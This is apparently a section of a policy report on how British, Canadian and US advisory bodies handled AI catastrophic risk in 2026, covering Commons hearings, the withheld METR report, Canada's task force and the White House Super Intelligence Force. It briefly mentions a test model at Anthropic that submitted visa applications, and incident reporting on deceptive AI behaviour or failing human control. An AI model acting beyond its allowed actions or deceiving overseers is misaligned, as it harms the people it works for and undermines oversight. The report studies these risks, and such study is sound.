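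That week Byrne also called AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and on September 22 the committee published invitations to four companies. Its announcement, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), included some of the questions MPs might ask. These included whether companies should be free to decide if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, and whether they would accept compulsory reporting of incidents such as deceptive behaviour or signs that human control was failing.

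The committee's list for its October 13 hearing in London, in *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, but not Coxon. Coxon had testified to New York City Council eight days earlier. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the same four companies could not tell the council how large the risk was.

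Kokotajlo told MPs that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high", as Koopman (2026) reports in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*. He said he had felt pressure to soften his public statements and that OpenAI had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Adler described resistance inside the company to calling its technology "dangerous", but he had left in late 2024 and accepted that the culture might have changed since.

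This testimony is most useful on what the witnesses saw themselves, such as what a company let its staff publish. It is weaker on the chance of disaster, which former employees can only forecast, like anyone else. Some of it was also two years old. The order of the hearing helped with both problems, because the committee put the former employees' evidence straight to Booth-Smith, for Anthropic, and to executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, then questioned de Zoete and two senior civil servants. None of the American or French bodies described so far is known to have put critics' evidence to companies so directly.

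The next day the committee opened a long-term inquiry. In its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne spoke of "disarray among the tech giants" over which rules were needed and said officials had admitted the government did not know how or when it would act. A chair launching an inquiry has reason to make the problem sound urgent, but his claim about the government fits what the AI minister, Narayan (2026), had already written to him on September 23, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

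### Ten gaps and a voluntary system

The committee published *Guardrails for growth* on November 18, five weeks after the hearing. Like the French commission, the MPs began with the economic gains, quoting estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. But they, unlike the commission, treated safety as a condition of those gains, arguing that people will not adopt a technology they don't trust.

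They identified ten gaps in Britain's protection. Several bear directly on catastrophe:

- The government has no legal power to demand access to a model.
- Nobody has to report serious incidents.
- Controls are too weak on models that companies use internally before release.
- Ministers cannot halt the deployment of a dangerous system.
- Employees who raise the alarm have too little protection.

The committee proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, along with targeted laws, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. These proposals go well beyond Clifford's plan. The government customarily has two months to respond, so it is not yet known whether it will adopt them.

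Access had been a problem before. Companies at Bletchley had agreed to let governments test their models before release, but in 2024 another committee of MPs found that AISI had been unable to get access to some developers' models, as Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. The committee wanted the government to name the developers that refused. In September 2026, a week after Clifford's job became public, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute.

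Ministers present the arrangement more favourably. In the written parliamentary exchange *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said on December 3 that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". This could be true even if AISI tests many of these models but not all, and the companies decide which ones it tests. He also said that the Prime Minister wanted international agreement on four "guardrails" and would put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20.

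### The unredacted METR report

A dispute in December tested how much MPs could learn from a document instead of a witness. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had spent the autumn studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI greatly accelerates AI development, governments have less time to notice a dangerous ability and respond. Anthropic gave METR internal data for the study and kept the right to remove confidential information before publication.

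It used that right extensively. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators said the company had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. They could still publish their main conclusions about risk and a table describing important evidence they could and could not discuss. They cautioned that much of the removed material had more than one plausible interpretation.

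Byrne asked for the full report on November 27. White, Anthropic's head for Britain and Ireland, refused on December 4. In her letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), she summarised the findings and said the company broadly agreed with them. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with substantial uncertainty. White said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

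Byrne (2026) replied that day under the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but said this did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced the concern that companies put competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

White's reason is partly about safety. If the hidden passages explain how to speed up AI research, a leak could worsen the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. Byrne's proposal addresses most of this concern, but it requires the company to trust the committee. In 2018 another Commons committee used its powers to obtain internal Facebook papers from a businessman visiting London. It then published many of them under parliamentary privilege, although a Californian court had sealed them. Anthropic's lawyers could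 reasonably worry that its documents would be published in the same way. The committee's eleven MPs might also struggle to interpret evidence that METR's researchers found ambiguous, unless they could get technical help from a body like AISI.

Still, METR's conclusions are among the most important evidence anyone has offered MPs about the pace of AI, and the company they concern decides how much of that evidence MPs can see. Select committees can in principle send for "persons, papers and records", but that power is hard to enforce against a company whose documents and executives are mostly in California. As of December 5, the request had produced two pages of correspondence, a public admission that the findings are hard to verify, and a deadline of December 11.

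## Canada's AI Strategy Task Force and its public consultation

Canada asked far more people for advice on AI than Britain did. In September 2025 its AI minister, Evan Solomon, named a task force that grew to 28 members. In October, more than 11,300 people and organisations answered a public consultation. Both fed into a national strategy published in June 2026. The government also released the members' reports, so readers can trace a proposal from one adviser's report through the official summary to the strategy.

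### Thirty days, eight themes

Solomon announced the task force on September 26 and set a "30-day national sprint" for October 1 to 31. Members were to consult their own networks and share their ideas in November. In the announcement by the Government of Canada (2025), Solomon said the resulting strategy would "help build the strongest economy in the G7". Like the American and French commissions, the task force was mainly meant to help its country get ahead, although safety was one of its eight themes.

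| Theme | Members | From industry |
|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption by industry and government | 3 | 1 |
| Commercialisation | 3 | 3 |
| Growing Canadian companies and attracting investment | 4 | 1 |
| Safe AI and public trust | 4 | 1 |
| Education and skills | 4 | 0 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 2 |
| Security | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 28 | 10 |

Industry members made up 36% of the task force, slightly more than on the American security commission and less than on the advisory committee. The count leaves out Alex LaPlante of the Royal Bank of Canada, which uses AI more than it sells it, and Cari Covent, whom the government listed as a technology executive without naming an employer. It also leaves out the heads of a trade group, a start-up programme and the policy group Build Canada, all of which are close to the technology business. Including all five people would bring the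 total to 15, just over half of the task force.

The safety theme had one industry member, Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of Cohere, a Toronto company that develops large language models. The others were Mary Wells, a dean of engineering; Taylor Owen, who directs a centre on media and democracy; and Doyin Adeyemi, a law and business student. None of the four was known mainly for work on catastrophic risk. The government assigned Sam Ramadori, the task force member whose employer was closest to that subject, to the security theme. He came from LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI that is safe by design.

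### How the government sorted 64,600 answers

The public consultation ran over the same 31 days. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department in charge, published the results in early February 2026. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), respondents gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions, an average of fewer than six each. About 83% of respondents wrote as individuals.

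Seven of the survey's questions were about commercialising AI and growing Canadian companies, and three were about safety and trust. No question mentioned catastrophe or loss of control. The closest was one in the security group about "emerging security risks" and how Canada could reduce future threats. Respondents could still have raised extinction unprompted.

ISED built an AI system that combined models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to clean the consultation responses and sort them by theme, question and sentiment. Staff reviewed the results at several stages and required the system to put at least 90% of responses in the right category. Outside researchers advised on the method, partly to help it find meaningful minority opinions. ISED took some of the summary's wording directly from the system's output.

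A 90% success rate could still leave about 6,500 answers misclassified. More importantly, the rate measures only how accurately answers were sorted, and a rare warning can be sorted correctly and still be left out of a 19-page summary. ISED didn't report how many people raised each concern, so readers can't tell from the summary which concerns were omitted because few people raised them. To find out, they can check the responses, which ISED also released.

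The department used the same approach on those reports, so a Cohere model helped to sort a report by Cohere's chief AI officer. Nothing suggests that the model favoured her, and three other companies' models and human reviewers were also involved. But the department describes its reporting as "unbiased", so it should have pointed out the overlap.

ISED's treatment of specialists had a larger gap. It received close to 300 additional policy papers and letters from individuals, academics, businesses, government bodies and non-profits, but did not summarise those from individuals or academics. That part of the summary would therefore have left out even a detailed paper on loss of control if an academic had sent it.

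### Who raised catastrophic risk

The official summary does not mention catastrophic or existential risk. ISED reported that the public's main worries were privacy, bias, lost jobs, the environment and foreign control of Canadian technology. The summary's closest references to catastrophic risk were concern about weak points in critical infrastructure and a call from non-profits for "threat containment policies".

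The task force reports were not very different, judging by BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*. A reporter at the technology news site read all 348 pages, but the article picked out the ideas BetaKit found most compelling, so the full reports may contain warnings it left out. On safety, Pineau wanted the government to "aggressively tackle the negative public sentiment" about AI, warning that investments would otherwise be lost. Adeyemi proposed "no go areas" for high-risk AI and a law on chatbot safety for young people.

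Owen (2026) wrote in *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* that he focused on the needs of democratic government because the subject was so broad. His recommendations covered citizens' safety, reliable information and democratic legitimacy, and he thought two existing legal frameworks could deliver most of them.

BetaKit highlights two proposals from Ramadori's report: a coalition of middle powers to develop AI independently of the United States and China, and a fund for AI with both civilian and military uses. The Logic, a business news site, quotes him on the need to overhaul procurement and get companies to adopt AI faster, drawing on his time running an AI start-up. These proposals got noticed rather than any warning about loss of control, which he might have been expected to raise given his employer's mission.

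Specialist groups focused on different risks. In its submission, the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO, 2025) asked for comprehensive legislation on trustworthy AI because government systems can affect people's liberty, benefits and access to health care. AIGS Canada (2025), an AI governance and safety group, warned on October 21 that companies were racing to build smarter-than-human systems and that Ottawa might have less than 18 months to act. This was the most direct warning of the month, but it appeared in the group's annual white paper, which may never have been part of the consultation.

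ISED's final strategy, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, cites research finding that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. It lists this alongside poor scores for AI training and concludes that "low literacy and low trust are the binding constraints" on using AI. The strategy treats the fear as an obstacle to adoption and does not address whether any of it is justified. Better training might reassure someone who misunderstands chatbots, but it would not resolve the concerns of Bengio, who is an expert in the technology.

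### What happened to the red lines

Among the proposals on the safety theme, Mary Wells's bears most directly on catastrophic risk. She suggested sorting AI uses by risk, as the European Union does, with "red lines" prohibiting deployment where the danger is too severe and too poorly understood. She also wanted a human involved whenever AI agents do critical work, and an independent body to monitor the government's use of AI.

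| Wells's proposal | Official summary, February 2026 | Final strategy, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers of risk | "Tiered risk assessments" | A voluntary-sounding label: certification to help people identify trustworthy products |
| Red lines | Absent | Absent |
| A human in the loop for critical AI agents | Human-in-the-loop systems in general | Human oversight of meaningful decisions in public services |
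| An independent regulator, ombudsman or commissioner | Independent auditing, dashboards and trust labels | No AI regulator |

The red lines were lost at the first step, when the summary kept the idea of assessing risk but dropped the ban that was supposed to follow from the worst assessments. It also dropped Adeyemi's "no go areas". When software and editors merge 32 reports into common themes, a specific prohibition could easily turn into general support for safeguards. The two members were a small minority of the 28-member task force, but they were half of those the government had asked about safety.

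Solomon's existing policy probably mattered more than the summary. The Canadian Press' *Solomon considering age restrictions for chatbots in privacy bill* (2025) reported on October 24, a week before the sprint ended, that he still rejected wide-ranging regulation of AI, though he was open to feedback and to acting on urgent problems. Red lines would have required him to change his mind. Daniel Debow, Build Canada's chair, was closer to the minister's position. The Logic reports that in his submission he opposed reviving the AI bill that had lapsed under the previous government and wanted any new rules to be "clear and lightweight".

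Other proposals did better. Shelly Bruce, a fellow at a policy institute, wanted security added to the work of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body that studies and tests advanced AI. The official summary doesn't mention the institute, but the strategy gives it $50 million to track emerging risks, do research and evaluate models. The government also promised to work with frontier AI companies against "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems". These measures could reduce catastrophic risk, though the strategy never uses the term. For comparison, small and medium-sized companies get another $700 million for computing power, and a programme to help artists use AI gets $50 million, as much as the institute.

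Patrick Pichette, a partner at the investment firm Inovia Capital, asked the government to declare and support national champions such as Cohere. BetaKit notes that Inovia is an investor in Cohere, which the government's list of members did not disclose. The strategy devotes a feature to Cohere and LawZero, promises to support Canadian foundation models and creates a $500 million fund that can buy shares in AI companies. It also praises a venture fund that Inovia had launched with a Montreal research institute. This outcome is good for Pichette's firm, but it is weak evidence of his influence because backing Canadian champions was one of the task force's themes before he wrote his recommendations.

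### The groups that refused to take part

Critics quickly objected to the process. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the Canadian Press that the task force was "skewed towards industry voices", in an October report carried by the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM. She thought the instruction for members to consult their networks sounded like "insider networking". Only three members were working on safety and trust at the time, though the government's list later had four. Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, also thought the membership leaned towards industry, but he liked the urgency because Canada was slow to adopt new technology.

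Civil liberties groups went further and boycotted the consultation. Their open letter, BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*, made three demands:

- Extend the deadline to February 2, 2026.
- Rebuild the task force to represent the people AI harms, including through human rights and civil liberties experts.
- Rewrite the survey, which they said used leading language and put business first.

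The letter had over 160 signatories that October. It lists ten kinds of harm, including racism, deepfake abuse, surveillance and teenage suicides linked to chatbots, but not extinction or loss of control. One item criticises how "prominent AI evangelists" think about intelligence. A task force chosen by these critics would have said more about human rights, but it might have paid no more attention to catastrophic risk than the real one did.

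Solomon's office defended the process without changing it. A spokesperson said the task force had "a diverse group of folks" from different regions and sectors. His communications director, Peter Wall, told the Saskatchewan station CJME that the government had designed the consultation to be "broad and multi-channel" because Canadians held a wide range of views on AI. Neither statement addressed the complaint about time. Scassa pointed out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the task force's reports did not come out until early February, while the public got no extension. The strategy was due by the end of 2025 but came out on June 4, 2026. The government could have granted the full extension critics wanted and still had four months to finish.

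The groups ran their own People's Consultation on AI from January 21 to March 23. ICLMG's announcement, *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI*, objected that AI rather than public officials was assessing responses to the government's consultation. That overstates the case, because ISED's staff did review the results. The organisers offered guides for people with different levels of knowledge and encouraged local discussions. According to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026), they received 65 submissions, and job losses were a common concern.

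Cynthia Khoo, one of the organisers, emailed them to the prime minister and two other ministers on March 30 and asked for an acknowledgement (email forwarded to a mailing list by Marita, 2026). The open letter had 275 signatories by then. The strategy came out two months later and credits the official consultation but not the alternative one.

### What Canada had adopted by December 2026

The strategy is the government's main answer to this advice. It does not go through the task force's recommendations or explain why ministers rejected any of them, whereas the British government responded to Matt Clifford's plan point by point. Several of the protections promised in the strategy, including new laws on privacy and online safety, need Parliament's approval. ISED's page on advisory bodies lists the task force's mandate as completed.

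Warnings of catastrophic risk also reached the minister from outside the task force. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, Solomon said the government was following the situation closely (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*, 2026). Two weeks later, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that Solomon had discussed an international AI safety body with his G7 counterparts. Bruce had suggested something similar, a new international secretariat, in her task force report, but the timing suggests that the events of that summer influenced Solomon more.

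On October 2, Prime Minister Mark Carney created a National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise on how the strategy develops. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 13 members without their employers. The council's remit includes faster adoption, national champions, computing infrastructure and making AI safer. Two task force members, Pichette and the economist Ajay Agrawal, have seats, as does Bengio, who was not on the task force.

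## Company chiefs as US government advisers: the 2024 safety board and the 2026 science council

The United States has twice gone further than Canada in taking advice from the AI industry, by appointing the heads of the largest companies as advisers. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security put them on an AI safety board, which lasted nine months, and in March 2026 President Trump put them on his council of science advisers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of its rival AMD sat on both. The science council now has to report to the government on several dangers that its members' own products could create.

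### The Homeland Security board, 2024–2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and airports. One kind of catastrophic risk, the failure of critical systems, was therefore central to the board's work, but its remit did not mention people losing control of advanced AI.

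Alejandro Mayorkas, then the homeland security secretary, named 22 members to the safety board on April 26, 2024. Thirteen of them ran companies, ten of which count as AI industry: OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, AMD, IBM, Adobe and Cisco. The AI industry therefore held 45% of the seats, almost the same share as on the National AI Advisory Committee. The other three ran Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. Northrop Grumman could arguably count as AI industry too, because it builds AI into weapons, and including it would raise the share to half.

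Five of the remaining nine came from civil rights groups, think tanks and other non-profits. The others were the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle, the White House science adviser and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded an AI start-up that year. None of the nine was known mainly for work on catastrophic risk. Two of the company chiefs, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had endorsed the warnings most publicly of all the members, by signing the extinction statement a year earlier.

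Critics questioned whether people who sell AI should advise on its safety. Some also noted that Meta, the best-known American developer of open models, had no seat. Mayorkas said he had deliberately left out social media companies. He defended choosing company chiefs by saying they understood that the board's job had nothing to do with winning business. His defense relied on trust, and the department could offer less of a check on the chiefs because the law it used to create the board lets the secretary exempt committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA).

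The board's one substantial product was a framework on roles and responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure, which the department published on November 14, 2024. It divided the work of keeping infrastructure safe among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Developers were to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessment of any model that posed heightened risks to infrastructure. Cloud providers were to watch for suspicious activity and report it.

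The framework's advice was voluntary but sensible. Companies would have found it awkward to reject advice their own chiefs had helped to shape, which is the main argument for having chiefs on a board. But the department published the framework nine days after Trump won the election. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the order behind the board, and the department's acting secretary ended the memberships of all its advisory committees. The companies kept whichever parts of the framework they liked, and nobody in government was responsible for checking which ones they kept.

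### Thirteen appointments to the science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is much older than the safety board and covers all of science. Each recent president has appointed his own council. Trump re-established it in January 2025 but named no members until March 25, 2026, when he appointed 13. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) lists their jobs.

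| Member | Main role when appointed | Industry member |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | General partner, Andreessen Horowitz (venture capital) | Yes |
| Sergey Brin | Google co-founder, back at the company working on AI | Yes |
| Safra Catz | Vice chair, Oracle | Yes |
| Michael Dell | Chief executive, Dell Technologies | Yes |
| Larry Ellison | Executive chairman, Oracle | Yes |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | Yes |
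| Lisa Su | Chief executive, AMD | Yes |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | Yes |
| Jacob DeWitte | Chief executive, Oklo (nuclear power) | No |
| Fred Ehrsam | Chief executive of a neurotechnology start-up | No |
| David Friedberg | Head of an investment firm in farming and biotech | No |
| John Martinis | Physicist, University of California, Santa Barbara | No |
| Bob Mumgaard | Chief executive, Commonwealth Fusion Systems | No |

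Eight of the 13 are industry members (62%), the highest share on any body described so far. Dell counts because his company sells servers for AI. The figure understates the council's ties to the AI industry, because Friedberg's firm and an investment firm that Ehrsam co-founded both hold stakes in companies that use or develop AI, and Oklo has a deal to supply Meta's data centres with nuclear power, according to R&D World's *A financial stake in AI* (2026). Catz had advised the government before, as a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

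Martinis is the council's only working university scientist. He shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in physics and is chief technology officer of a quantum computing start-up. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* compares the council with its two predecessors, not counting the chairs.

| Council | Members | University researchers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, first term | 13 | 7 | 6 |
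| Biden | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| Trump, second term (March 2026) | 13 | 1 | 12 |

Taylor found that earlier presidents usually chose heads of research or chief technology officers from industry, rather than chief executives. There were exceptions, such as Eric Schmidt, who was running Google when he joined President Obama's council. Su previously served under Biden, and Dell under George W. Bush. Of the seven industry members who served at some point in Trump's first term, only two were chief executives.

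The balance may change, because the council can have up to 24 members and the White House promised more appointments "in the near future". Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told Scientific American that a council's membership usually reflects the president's priorities, in this case AI, quantum computing and nuclear fusion. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist, complained that the council had "Not a single biologist". The lack of biologists became a practical problem in October, when biosecurity appeared on the council's agenda. In March, the complaint had seemed to be about research funding.

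Fortune (2026) noted that the council also lacks Altman, Elon Musk and anyone from Microsoft. Nobody from Anthropic has a seat either. The newer council has a larger share of industry members than the safety board had, but less direct knowledge of the most capable models, because the board included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. A president can also choose which of the industry's views to hear by choosing which executives to appoint, and the council has fewer members who publicly voice concern about AI. Huang rejects the warnings of catastrophe, and Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that more technology can solve any material problem. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March, became co-chair of the council and later opposed September's calls for a slowdown.

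Sacks said the council would make recommendations to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. The other co-chair, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, mentioned American leadership and "opportunities and challenges" for workers.

Biden's council did not assess catastrophic risk from AI either. Its AI report was about scientific research, and the mathematician Terence Tao presented it at a public meeting in April 2024. According to the minutes (PCAST, 2025), Tao explained that Biden's executive order had assigned the topics of national security, education and jobs to other agencies. Unlike under the later council, those agencies' work did not then depend on a panel made up mostly of AI executives.

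### Disclosure, recusal and waivers

FACA covers the council because it is a presidential committee, but the act's balance requirement has had little effect. The founding order, quoted in AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026), requires members to have "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation", a requirement that a dozen technology executives can satisfy.

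It is unclear whether the White House appointed the members as industry representatives or as special government employees, who are subject to disclosure and recusal rules. The conflict rule for employees covers matters in which the employee "or someone connected to them" has a financial interest, according to a report on another part of the administration by GAO, Congress's audit office. If Huang is a special government employee, the rule would therefore cover Nvidia's financial interests as well as his personal shares.

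Even so, Huang could probably work on a general report about AI risk without a waiver, because the rule may not cover general policy advice. He would more likely need one to make a recommendation about a single company or contract. The rule is therefore stricter on these narrow questions than on whether the government should put limits on the whole industry.

The most detailed public figures are for Sacks. Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) cites a New York Times analysis that counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosure, 449 of them in AI. He and his firm had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency investments by the time he joined the administration. In 2025 the White House gave him waivers so that he could advise it on both AI and cryptocurrency. It is not publicly known whether any of the 13 members has a waiver.

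The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, also lists members' political spending. Andreessen gave $12.5 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a fund that supports candidates friendly to AI, and his firm has at least 125 current AI investments. According to R&D World, these include OpenAI, Musk's xAI and Mistral, the French company whose chief executive sat on France's commission. The group concludes that the council exists to let executives lobby the president without hiring lobbyists. Its list is good evidence that members have a great deal at stake, but its conclusion is a prediction about their behaviour, made in May before the council had been asked for anything on AI risk.

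### From a state dinner to an accord

The request came out of a few hurried weeks in the autumn. After Amodei and other company chiefs called for a slowdown in September, Trump said his administration would watch the industry "closely through the Department of Justice". He also decided that the government would now call the technology "super intelligence". On September 29 he hosted AI executives for lunch in the East Room of the White House, and by the end of the day they had a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

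Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before. According to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Gold's article and a later one in Politico, Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles for the coming meeting and sent round a draft, and Huang gathered support among the guests. Politico's five sources described Zuckerberg as the chief architect, though two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text.

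All of these sources are anonymous, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. But two news organisations separately reported the same account, and Zuckerberg sounded as if he felt responsible for the accord when he called it "a start" to reporters outside the White House.

The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI signed an accord, as did Trump. The companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by their boards. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and no timetable. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the accompanying lunch, but their companies did not sign.

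Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the US government was considering giving it legal force. If that happens, a text that a company chief drafted in about a week could become the basis of federal regulation.

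Independent audits could reduce catastrophic risk if the auditors get real access to models and can publish what they find. The accord lets the companies decide both. Britain's experience with voluntary testing, and the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, suggest that companies will grant access when it suits them. The accord's best feature is that Amodei and Huang, who disagree about almost everything in this area, agreed to the same minimum.

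### Four officials and a 120-day clock

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force, on Sunday, October 4. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that it has no statutory authority, so it can recommend and persuade but cannot give companies orders. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

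The four leaders all trained as lawyers:

- Jay Clayton, the chair, is director of national intelligence. He was a corporate lawyer and led the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, in Trump's first term.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Before that he was Virginia's solicitor general.
- Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, was chief business officer at Uber.
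- Scott Kupor runs the government's personnel office. He came from Andreessen Horowitz, where he was a managing partner.

Kupor therefore helps to lead a task force that will receive advice from his former firm's co-founder on an industry in which the firm has a large stake. He has been relaxed about such overlaps. *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026), an April article on his programme for bringing private-sector workers into government, reported that he would not rule out the risk of conflicts of interest. None of this shows that he has favoured anyone, and he is only one of the task force's four leaders.

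Clayton's experience may matter more. As head of the markets regulator, he oversaw FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, expects Clayton to encourage the six companies to set up a similar body for AI, as he writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*.

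The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period ending on February 12, 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, first reported that the task force would commission a report from PCAST on the risks of AI. The report is to cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses); and "model control and accountability".

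Those three areas cover most of what this report calls catastrophic risk, including loss of control, which the American security commission and the French commission barely discussed. On paper, this is the most direct request for advice on catastrophic risk that any national advisory body described here has received.

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. Michael will build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and their first case concerned a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. But the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to a White House account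 cited by Bloomberg, so it is unclear how the leaders would enforce their warning.

### Who is writing the risk report

Subcommittees do most of the council's work, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre in Washington, usually prepare its reports. If they are preparing this one, people with no stake in AI companies may be writing most of the text. As of early December, the White House had not publicly named the drafters or the outside experts they were consulting. Gold reports that the force promised to "engage with frontier model developers" throughout its work.

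Nothing from the report had appeared by then. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, still treated the force's task as unfinished on December 3. Ten weeks remained, so this was not a sign of delay. But the council has less time than the force if the officials are to read the council's findings before making their own recommendations.

Readers may learn little about how the council reached those findings. It must meet in public, but FACA's openness rules do not apply to the subcommittees that do most of the work. The Super Intelligence Force is entirely exempt because all its members are federal officials. One remaining safeguard is that the president must give Congress a response to the council's public report.

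To write a serious section on model control, the council will have to judge whether voluntary audits are enough. Two of its members, Zuckerberg and Huang, reportedly helped create that policy; Zuckerberg is said to have written the promise to hold the audits, with Huang's help. They could recuse themselves from that section. Otherwise, the council could add a dissenting note or publish outside reviews of the draft, so that readers could see whether anyone had challenged them.

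### The testing centre and the White House

The government's own AI testing centre, a small division of the Commerce Department, is an obvious source of independent evidence for such a report, but it is in poor shape. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

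Garance Burke reported on November 8 that the White House had recently asked officials at the US centre for AI safety to report informally to one of its offices (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). Burke's sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff. The centre had no permanent leader. Its director had been hired and fired within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Its $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

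A separate report supports the outline of this account. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from The Information, a technology news site, about a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited the two men to help manage the centre. The Information cited a White House official and a senior Commerce official, so people inside the government confirmed that the White House was taking closer control.

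Critics told the AP that political appointees or the technology industry might get findings changed or toned down. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both are guesses, and nobody has produced a test result that the White House altered. The October plan also cannot explain the centre's silence, which had begun by August.

The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had established the Super Intelligence Force and commissioned the PCAST report, and that he would ensure "continued U.S. leadership" in the technology. In effect, it offered the council's report as reassurance about the testing centre. Neither can replace the other, because testers find out what a particular model can do by trying it, while a council reviews evidence gathered by others.

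The arrangement also gives Kratsios a lot of control. He co-chairs the council that is assessing the risks and would supervise officials from the centre that tests for them. If a test produced an embarrassing result, he could decide whether the council heard about it. A simple remedy would be for the centre to resume publishing.

### Why ask company chiefs at all?

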